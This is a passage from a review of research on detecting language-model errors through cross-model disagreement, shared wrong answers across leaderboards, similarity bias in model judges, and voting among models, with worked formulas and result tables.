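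The two-stage check has an obvious gap. A self-consistent error has almost no spread, so the system accepts it without consulting the verifier.

### Checking answers that a model repeats

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that these low-spread answers are where other models help most. Let *A* be the average similarity between two samples from the model under test, and *B* the average similarity between its samples and those of other models. They define three scores:

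within-model spread = 1 − *A*

cross-model gap = *A* − *B*

total = spread + gap = 1 − *B*

They call the spread aleatoric uncertainty and the gap epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model's samples all match, so *A* is 1, but their average similarity to the other models' answers is only 0.3. The spread is 0, and the gap and the total are both 0.7. If another model's samples have an average similarity of 0.4 both to one another and to the other models' answers, the spread is 0.6 and the gap is 0.

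Because *A* cancels out, the total is the average dissimilarity between the model's answers and those of the other models. Splitting the total into two parts helps explain why a score is high, but computing the total doesn't require separately measuring the model's consistency with itself.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ten tasks. Seven were question-answering datasets, and the other three were school mathematics, German-to-English translation and news summaries. The researchers measured similarity with embeddings and had Llama-3-70B grade the answers. To keep the number of samples equal, they computed the spread from ten samples from one model and the total from two samples from each of the five models. The table gives the AUROC for seven of the tasks, averaged over the five models.

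| Task | Within-model spread | Cross-model gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-to-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Trivia | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Search-engine questions | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

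The total was the best of the three scores on every task in the table, while the gap alone was close to chance on several. But two of the three largest improvements are uncertain because each task had only 100 prompts, and on the conversation and translation tasks each model made three to nine errors.

To study confident errors, Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the tasks and took the 5% of answers with the lowest spread. Wrong answers in this group had a significantly larger gap than right ones. The difference faded as spread increased, partly because of how the gap is calculated. A model whose samples vary has a low *A*, which keeps the gap small even if the other models disagree with it. Still, at low spread the gap is almost the same as the total, so the result supports consulting other models on the answers that the two-stage check would accept.

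Selective answering improved less than the AUROC suggests. When the system withheld the 20% of answers with the highest scores, using the total instead of the spread raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA and from 69.0% to 70.2% on trivia, but lowered it from 54.8% to 54.2% on mathematics and from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA. However, the total gave the lowest error rate on all ten tasks when the error rate was averaged over all possible shares of withheld answers.

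The gap detected errors better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets). This fits the theory, since disagreement points to error when models give the same right answers but different wrong ones. When each model is right on different questions, the others often contradict a correct answer. Summaries cause a further problem because good summaries of one article can have little in common.

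Drawing more samples from one model did not make up for the lack of other models. On trivia questions, drawing 20 samples from Qwen2.5-7B instead of 5 raised the AUROC of its spread from 0.78 to 0.84, while the total from one sample of each of the five models had an AUROC of 0.93. All five models showed the same pattern. The size of the advantage is less certain, because this experiment's totals are higher than those in the paper's main trivia results, and the paper doesn't explain why.

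### Having the second model read the answer

Gorbett and Jana instead have the verifier read an answer that the first model wrote at temperature 0. One pass through the verifier gives a probability for every possible token at each position.

Their first score, cross-model perplexity, measures how improbable the verifier finds the tokens that the first model wrote. If the question is *x* and the answer has *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, the score is

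CMP = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁))

The score is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities for the answer's tokens. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, their geometric mean is 0.1 and the score is 10.

The second score, cross-model entropy, measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability at each position, averaged over the answer:

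CME = −(1/*T*) Σₜ Σₖ p(*k* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) log p(*k* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token *k* in the vocabulary.

Suppose that in the war question each year is one token, and the verifier gives 1941 a probability of 0.9 and 1942 a probability of 0.1. The cross-model perplexity is 10 if the first model answered 1942 and 1.1 if it answered 1941. The cross-model entropy is 0.33 nats in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which year the first model wrote. For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy therefore measures only the verifier's uncertainty about the question. In longer answers, earlier tokens affect the verifier's probabilities for later ones, so the entropy can also reflect the answer.

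The researchers formed pairs from seven models that ranged from 270 million to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the entropy of the first model's own probabilities. Cross-model perplexity did better in 12 of the 15 pairs. The next table compares more signals, using only pairs in which the verifier was over five percentage points more accurate than the first model.

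| Error signal | MMLU | Trivia with a passage | Trivia without a passage | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's own entropy | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Asking the verifier if the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
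| Whether the two models' answers match | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The verifier's yes or no verdicts were little better than guessing on three of the four tests. Its token probabilities contained much more information about the answer than its verdicts did.

But having the verifier answer the question and checking whether the two answers matched did better than either reading score on all four tests. This takes more compute when answers are long, since the verifier may have to write up to 256 tokens for a mathematics problem. For a one-letter answer, writing takes about as much compute as reading, so there is little reason to use perplexity instead. If several models already run on the same tasks, comparing their answers takes almost no extra compute. The testbed in *Beyond Leaderboards*, for example, stores every model's results on each unit of software, so finding disagreements takes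 only a database query.

Cross-model perplexity did badly on trivia questions for many of the model pairs. When the models had a passage to consult, it had a lower AUROC than the first model's own entropy in 9 of 14 pairs, including all six pairs of similar size. With Mistral-7B as the first model and Qwen-7B as the verifier, its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the verifier may lack the same knowledge as the first model, and note that perplexity also penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

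The results for trivia questions with a passage may also contain grading errors. Llama-3-8B got 43% of questions right with the passage and 67% without it, although the passage should have helped. The eight-token limit on answers may have cut some off before the relevant words.

### Using disagreement to choose a model

An error signal can also determine which questions go to a stronger model, a process called routing. A cheaper model answers first, and the stronger model reads that answer but writes its own only if the error score is high. Suppose the cheaper model is 60% accurate, the stronger one is 80% accurate, and routing the 30% of questions with the highest error scores gives an overall accuracy of 74%. Routing has then recovered 14 of the 20 percentage points between the two models, or 70% of the gap.

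Gorbett and Jana average this fraction over all possible shares of questions passed on. Picking questions at random would score 0.5, because accuracy would rise in proportion to the share. They describe random routing as scoring 0, which doesn't follow from their formula. For pairs that differed by more than five points in accuracy, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.80 on MMLU, compared with 0.55 for the first model's entropy. The improvement was much smaller on mathematics, from 0.58 to 0.63, and almost zero on trivia with a passage.

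Routing requires the second model to be better on the questions it receives, so these results are weak evidence about whether two equally good models can check each other.

### Is the second model better, or just different?

If a verifier helps because it is more accurate than the model it checks, a developer might do better to use the verifier to produce the answers, and no model would be left to check the most accurate one. If the benefit comes from different training, a weaker model could still find some of the best model's errors.

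If a verifier is always right, any answer that doesn't match its answer is wrong. Some of the mathematics results come close to this. Llama-1B got 37% of the problems right, and checking whether its answers matched those of Qwen-7B, which got 90% right, gave an AUROC of 0.985. With Llama-3-8B as the verifier, which got 61% right, the AUROC was 0.875. For Qwen-0.5B, the AUROC was 0.970 with Qwen-7B as the verifier and 0.910 with Llama-3-8B. The more accurate verifier did better whether or not it was from the same family as the model being checked.

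Gorbett and Jana argue that on MMLU, how much two models differ matters more than the gap in their ability. Across model pairs, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity had almost no correlation with the gap in accuracy (0.12), and some of the best pairs were models of similar size. On trivia questions that came with a passage, the correlation was 0.63, so they conclude that a stronger verifier helps there.

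Their MMLU results look different if we compare verifiers for the same first model. The table shows the AUROC of cross-model perplexity, with each model's accuracy in brackets.

| First model | Qwen-7B (72%) | Llama-3-8B (62%) | OLMo-7B (56%) | Llama-1B (43%) | Qwen-0.5B (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-270M (24%) | 0.83 | 0.71 | – | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-0.5B (42%) | 0.84 | 0.75 | – | 0.58 | – |
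| Llama-1B (43%) | 0.79 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| OLMo-7B (56%) | 0.90 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B (56%) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B (62%) | 0.69 | – | – | – | – |

Within most rows, the score falls sharply as the verifier gets less accurate. The correlation across all pairs hides this because it mixes different first models, some of which make errors that are easier to detect. Models of similar size can also differ a lot in ability. OLMo-7B and Qwen-7B, the best pair in the table, differ by 15 percentage points.

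Five pairs across the MMLU and trivia tests provide a more direct test because the two models' accuracies were within three points of each other. Cross-model perplexity did worse than the first model's own entropy in all five, so using a different model as the verifier was not enough.

A related verifier was no worse than an unrelated one. In seven comparisons, Qwen-0.5B or Llama-1B was checked by both a larger model from the same family and an unrelated model about as large as that verifier. The related verifier's perplexity score was higher in all seven, though once by only 0.001. In three of them, including the one with the 0.001 difference, the related model was the less accurate verifier. One possible reason is that related models assign high probability to similar wording, so perplexity depends less on style, but this explanation was not tested.

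All of their verifiers were at least as accurate as the first model, so these experiments can't show whether a weaker verifier helps. Xue and colleagues did test weaker verifiers, and found that Llama-2-13B could help detect errors by the much stronger Llama-3-70B. The improvement was largest when they consulted Llama-2-13B on only some of the questions and shrank when they consulted it on more. Hamidieh and colleagues likewise found that four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters helped detect errors by Qwen2.5-32B on trivia questions.

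These results show that a verifier need not be better overall. They do not isolate the effect of different training, because a model that is worse on average may still correctly answer some questions that the stronger one gets wrong. Adding answers from weaker models can also make errors harder to detect. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on school mathematics, and including the others' answers lowered the AUROC for detecting its errors from 0.73 to 0.63.

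Hamidieh and colleagues also replaced the other models with copies of the model under test, after adding random noise to the copies' weights. The copies had no new training, so any gain would have to come from the noise. They sometimes improved error detection, but less than models from other families did. Separately trained models therefore contribute something that adding noise to one model doesn't, which could be different knowledge, different tendencies or both.

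Separating the two explanations would require several verifiers that are equally accurate on the same questions but differ in how similar they are to the first model. Tan and colleagues came closer to this by comparing equal-sized verifiers from two families, but the unrelated verifier's advantage was tiny, and verifiers of equal size may not be equally accurate. The experiments show that the verifier's ability has a large effect, but they provide weaker evidence that different training helps separately.

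### Evidence from stronger models

Most of these models are small and old. The main experiments by Gorbett and Jana and by Hamidieh and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the largest models Xue and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. Stronger models make fewer errors, and the errors that remain may be harder for another model to detect.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Using the total instead of the within-model spread raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude. Claude's improved score is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and both models have since been superseded.

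*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since at most one of three different labels can match the expert's. In a preliminary test, labels varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. Prompting models to imitate individual experts produced little variation.

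*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests the most recent models on review, where a model reads a piece of work and lists its errors. The study used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in new sessions, without the conversation in which it had written them, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models also reviewed them.

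Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Both found 41% of the planted errors that at least one of them found, compared with 52% for separate reviews by the same model. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its improvement over two Claude reviews could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the outside models, scored no higher than Claude did when Claude reviewed its own work.

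Song acknowledges that the design does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one. Another limitation is that the planted errors may differ from the mistakes Claude makes on its own, which another Claude session would be most likely to overlook. The records of the Claude reviews lack the model's original output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

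## Records of the wrong answers that models share

Public leaderboards store many models' answers to the same questions along with the correct answers, so researchers can use them to count the errors that a comparison of two models would miss.

### Why overall agreement misleads

The share of questions on which two models agree is weak evidence about their errors, since accurate models agree mostly because they are right. Suppose two models make independent errors on four-option questions and pick wrong options at random. They agree on 33% of the questions if each is 50% accurate, and on 81% if each is 90% accurate. In both cases, their answers match on only a third of the questions that both get wrong.

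Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models miss and measuring how often their wrong answers match. This is the matching rate *s* from the probability formula.

The number of errors a comparison overlooks depends on both the matching rate and the share of questions it applies to. A matching rate of one third on 30% of the questions hides more shared errors (10% of all questions) than a rate of 100% on 2%.

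### Matching rates on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues used answers from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Matching rate expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
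| Average matching rate | 42% | 60% |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance figures are the matching rates expected if models that answer wrongly pick at random among the wrong options. A question with *k* options has *k* − 1 wrong ones, so two random picks match with probability 1/(*k* − 1). HELM's higher matching rate therefore comes partly from its shorter lists of options. The two results are closer when expressed as a share of the distance from chance to perfect matching, at 34% for Hugging Face and 40% for HELM.

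An earlier, smaller study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024), found the same pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question. Every pair matched on wrong answers more often than chance predicts, by about 3 standard deviations for the least similar pair and 13 for the median pair. These figures indicate how unlikely the excess is to be luck. They don't measure its size, because the same matching rate produces a larger figure when two models both miss more of the same questions.

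Results from different studies are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) samples each model five times per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and divides the matching wrong answers by all pairings in which at least one model is wrong. The choice of total makes a large difference on HELM, where Kim and colleagues estimate that an average pair of models from different companies gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong and 24% of the time when at least one is.

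### Which models share errors

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the matching rate changes with each feature of a pair when the other features are held fixed. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the estimated rate was 40% for an otherwise average pair with different developers and different base architectures (the underlying network designs). A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points, and a shared architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also matched more often.

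More accurate models had higher matching rates, especially when both models in the pair were accurate. On HELM, the regression predicts a matching rate of 74% for two models from different companies when both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% when both are one standard deviation below. On Hugging Face, the figures are 45% and 39%. HELM includes many commercial models whose architecture isn't public, so the regression couldn't separate the effect of architecture there.

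These features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. Two Llama models, one of which can also process images, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed, which makes sense because one builds on the other. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 matched on 99.87%, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Both models missed about 22% of all the questions, so they gave the same wrong answer roughly 3,000 times. A user who checked one model's answers against the other's would find almost none of those errors.

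When answers are numbers, researchers can correlate the sizes of the errors instead of counting matches. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For an average pair of models from different companies, the estimated correlation between their errors was 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

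Such correlations can overstate how much the models' flaws overlap, because every model's error is measured from the same reference value. For example, if a human rater is unusually harsh on one résumé, all the models will seem to rate it too highly. Similarly, if an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast will have given it too low a probability.

### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

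*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares two models on all the questions, not only those that both miss, and subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

The calculation starts with observed agreement. If model 1 gives option *o* the probability *p*₁(*o*) and model 2 gives it *p*₂(*o*), the chance that one draw from each model matches is the sum of the products over the options. Averaging over *N* questions gives

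observed = (1/*N*) Σ Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*), summed over questions and options

Next comes the agreement expected from two independent models. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and let *m* be the average of 1/(*k* − 1) over the questions. Then

expected = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)*m*

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. A positive score, up to a maximum of 1, means they agree more often than that, and a negative score means they agree less often.

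Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions that each have two options.

| | Correct option | Model 1: A, B | Model 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| Second question | B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 |

On the first question, the models match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. On the second, the probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so observed agreement is the average of the two, 0.61. Model 1 gives the correct options an average probability of (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and model 2's average is also 0.55. Each question has only one wrong option, so *m* is 1 and expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or 0.21.

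An older measure, error consistency, gives this pair a perfect score of 1 because both models favour the right option on the first question and the wrong one on the second. The measure does not account for how confident the models are, and on questions with more than two options, it also counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

CAPA and the matching rate measure different things. In the probability table's example of correlated errors, both models are 80% accurate. They both miss 15% of the questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those. If each model puts all its probability on its chosen option, CAPA is 0.54. If their wrong answers matched only at the chance rate of one third, CAPA would still be 0.42. Most of this pair's score therefore comes from missing the same questions rather than from giving the same wrong answers.

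Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and the trend held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro.

This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found, but it isn't fully independent confirmation, because both teams took answers from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. The trend appeared with error consistency and with a version of CAPA that ignores probabilities, but not with a measure of the distance between the models' probability distributions. That measure doesn't adjust for accuracy, so accurate models should look more alike on it even without shared errors, which makes the missing trend harder to explain.

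### When a model grades other models

Shared errors matter when developers use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues tested this by treating a judge model's own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose a judge that is 80% accurate grades a model that is 60% accurate, marking an answer correct when it matches its own. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. They give the same wrong answer on 60% of that 15%, or 9% of all questions. The judge therefore marks 55% + 9% = 64% of the answers correct, which is 4 points above the model's actual accuracy.

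If the judge instead grades a model that is 90% accurate, both might be right on 76% of the questions and both wrong on 6%. With the same matching rate, the model gets a grade of about 80%, about 10 points below its true accuracy, because the judge marks the model's answer as wrong whenever the model is right and the judge isn't.

Judges usually read an answer and decide whether it is correct, without comparing it to an answer of their own. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models this way, using 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without the multiple-choice options. The judges saw the models' open-ended answers but no answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, from the models' multiple-choice answers to the same questions.

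The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges and deserve higher scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model scored higher, at 51% compared with 41%.

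Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Kim and colleagues recommend using graded data to measure the bias for each combination of judge and model.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models get so many exam questions right that they leave few errors to compare. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in February 2026. Each model answered 100 four-option questions in English and in Turkish, with its reasoning mode on. The models gave 23 wrong answers out of 1,000, on 12 questions.

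Five questions received two or more wrong answers, and the wrong answers to each question were all the same option. For example, the models that misidentified the smallest human chromosome all chose 22. Chromosome 21 has fewer base pairs, but the traditional numbering suggests that 22 is the smallest.

The perfect match is weaker evidence that different models share wrong answers because the counts pool both languages, so one model could have made the same error twice. The study's breakdown by language shows that 13 of the 23 errors occurred in only one language, so the other ten are five cases in which a model missed the same question in both. Three questions had two errors each, and both could come from one model. The remaining two questions had five errors each, so at least three models must have missed each of them. Different models are therefore certain to have shared a wrong answer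 on only those two questions. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and note that they didn't compare the matches with what independent errors would produce.

*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* (Basdemirci and Tassoker, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 233 questions from Turkey's medical specialty exam. The models made 5, 9 and 8 errors. All three missed the same four questions, whereas independent errors at those rates would produce about 0.007 such questions on average.

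In Basdemirci and Tassoker's study, Gemini and Claude had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.45. Independent errors would give a kappa near 0, so this is evidence that the two models tend to miss the same questions. Basdemirci and Tassoker consider 0.45 low and give it as one reason for concluding that the models have distinct error patterns. Their tables mark each answer only as correct or incorrect, so they show how often the models were wrong together but not how often they gave the same wrong answer.

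Small counts like these give unstable estimates. The other two models shared four of GPT-5.1's five errors, or 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 38% to 96%. These studies suggest that recent models still share errors, but they can't show whether matching rates have risen or fallen since the leaderboard studies.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some apparent shared errors are correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. If the key gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, two models that both reply 1941 add to the matching rate, although their agreement is a sign that they are right.

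Bradley examined the 160 MMLU-Pro questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option on each question. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, so the models often chose different wrong options even on questions they all missed.

On seven of the 160 questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked as wrong. According to the test developers' list of questionable items, six of the seven questions were faulty, because the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Near-unanimous agreement against the key was therefore a better sign of a bad key than of a shared misconception.

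Bradley considers such cases exceptional, and judging from his numbers, they probably explain little of the overall matching. The median pair of models missed about 4,590 of the same questions. Even if the key were wrong on all 160 questions that every model missed, those would make up only 3.5% of that pair's joint errors. For the pair with the fewest joint errors, 994, the share would be 16%. These figures aren't strict upper limits, because they leave out faulty questions on which at least one model chose the key's wrong answer.

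Faulty answer keys could help explain why matching rates rise with accuracy. Suppose a test has 20 questions with a wrong key, and both models in any pair give the true answer to all of them. Those answers are marked wrong, and they all match. On the other questions where both models are marked wrong, their answers match 40% of the time. If both models in a weak pair are marked wrong on 400 questions, including these 20, their matching rate is (0.4 × 380 + 20)/400, or 43%. If both models in a strong pair are marked wrong on only 60, their rate is (0.4 × 40 + 20)/60, or 60%. The strong pair has a higher matching rate even though its real errors match no more often.

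The medical exam results need the same check, because Basdemirci and Tassoker treated the official answer key as correct for exams from 2011 to 2025. One of the four questions that all three models missed was about the diagnostic criteria for coeliac disease. Such criteria can change after an exam, so someone should compare the key with current guidance before counting the question as a shared error.

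### Why models make the same real mistakes

Models choose some wrong options more often than others. Exam writers often write wrong options that look plausible, and a model that can't answer a question won't pick among them at random. Bradley took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages that contained the answers and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions as well, it still chose particular options much more often than others, so an option's wording can make a model more likely to choose it even without a question.

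If models share these preferences, they can give the same wrong answers more often than chance without having learned the same false fact. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that more accurate models may prefer the closer ones. Two accurate models could then choose the same nearly correct answer, while two weaker models choose different, worse answers.

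Common ancestry is another cause. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of other models, and in the regression, models with the same developer or architecture match more often. When Bradley grouped models by their shared errors, Anthropic's models formed one cluster and most of Meta's Llama models another. But ancestry can't explain all of the matching, because pairs with different developers and architectures still had an estimated matching rate of 40% on Hugging Face, about three times the chance rate.

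Goel and colleagues tried to separate the effect of architecture from other influences by using two models from the Falcon3 family. One is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and the other uses a design called Mamba. They compared both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar accuracy. The table gives the CAPA scores before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and replies.

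| Pair | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Before instruction tuning, the two Falcon models were more similar to each other than either was to Llama or Mistral, despite their different designs. After tuning, every pair was more similar, and the Falcon transformer was closer to Llama and Mistral than to the other Falcon model. Across the 130 models, similarity also rose faster with accuracy among those that were instruction-tuned. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune their models on similar data, but comparing a few finished models can't isolate the effect of the data.

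Shared training text is a plausible cause of errors such as the one about chromosome 22, since older textbooks repeat the traditional answer. It is also the hardest cause to test, because the developers of commercial models don't publish their training data. The explanations also overlap, since an outdated fact that appears in every model's training data makes the matching exam option attractive.

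Models with no common training could still miss the same questions because those questions are hard. Goel and colleagues checked this by grouping questions by the share of models that answered them correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same at every level and only slightly higher for the hardest questions, so they conclude that difficulty explains little of the rise in similarity as models become more accurate. However, the check doesn't rule out that attractive wrong options lead models to the same wrong answers, since such options can occur on questions of any difficulty.

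### Why one study found so little overlap

Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, which seems to conflict with the leaderboards' average matching rates of 42% and 60%.

Much of the gap could come from the different denominators. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models miss, while the 9.6% is a share of all questions on which Qwen repeats an error, including those Llama gets right. Tan and colleagues also require Llama to repeat the error in every sample, whereas the leaderboards record one answer per model.

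An invented example shows how both results could hold for the same two models. Suppose Qwen makes self-consistent errors on 1,000 questions. Llama, a much larger model, answers 600 of them correctly. Of the other 400, it gives varying answers to 240 and repeats the same wrong answer to 160. If 60% of those repeated answers match Qwen's, the models share 96 self-consistent errors, or 9.6% of the 1,000.

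A four-option question has only three wrong options, so some wrong answers match by luck. An open question may have hundreds of possible wrong answers, and Goel and colleagues treated the chance of a lucky match as zero when they adapted CAPA to open answers. An overlap of 9.6% is substantial compared with a baseline near zero. The true overlap may be higher, because the entailment test can count two versions of the same mistake as different if one contains more detail.

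The 9.6% is encouraging for someone who wants to use Llama to check Qwen, but it probably underestimates the share of Qwen's errors that Llama would miss. If Llama answers only once, it may also give Qwen's wrong answer on some of the questions where its samples vary. The figure comes from a single pair of models, and the larger one did the checking.

A direct comparison would require asking the same models the same questions in both formats and calculating the matching rate for each format. Goel and colleagues collected answers in both formats for 8,707 questions but measured similarity only on the multiple-choice versions.

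## Tests of whether consensus among models marks the truth

If models often make the same mistakes, a vote among them may produce a wrong answer. Several studies from 2026 measured how often this happens by comparing the majority's answer with the correct one.

### Five ways of voting on yes/no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on four sets of yes/no or true/false questions. They used 35 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 100 questions from each of the other three sets. BoolQ covers facts, Com2Sense covers whether everyday scenarios make sense, and a set the researchers wrote covers events after the models' training data ended.

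Each model answered every question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1. The researchers held votes within each model and among all five, which gave 125 votes per question. They tried five voting rules:

- The most common answer wins.
- The answer from the sample with the highest stated confidence wins.
- Each vote counts in proportion to its stated confidence.
- Each vote counts in proportion to how popular the model expects that answer to be.
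- The answer that is more popular than the models predicted wins.

The last rule, called "surprisingly popular", is meant for questions that most people get wrong. Suppose 80% of a group think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 95% of the group to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that many people think it is Philadelphia, so they expect 80% to give that answer. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% say Philadelphia, fewer than predicted, so the rule rejects it. The rule works if a minority knows the truth and can predict the majority's error.

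None of the rules was reliably better than taking a single answer. The table compares the average accuracy of single answers with that of a majority vote among 25 answers from the same model, both at a temperature of 1. The researchers did not report Com2Sense results for Gemma.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: single, vote | BoolQ: single, vote | Future events: single, vote | Com2Sense: single, vote |
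|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27%, 29% | 61%, 61% | 53%, 54% | – |
| GPT-oss-20B | 10%, 12% | 74%, 80% | 50%, 49% | 63%, 39% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12%, 9% | 80%, 80% | 49%, 45% | 65%, 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28%, 25% | 75%, 77% | 50%, 50% | 52%, 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21%, 20% | 70%, 70% | 52%, 52% | 76%, 77% |

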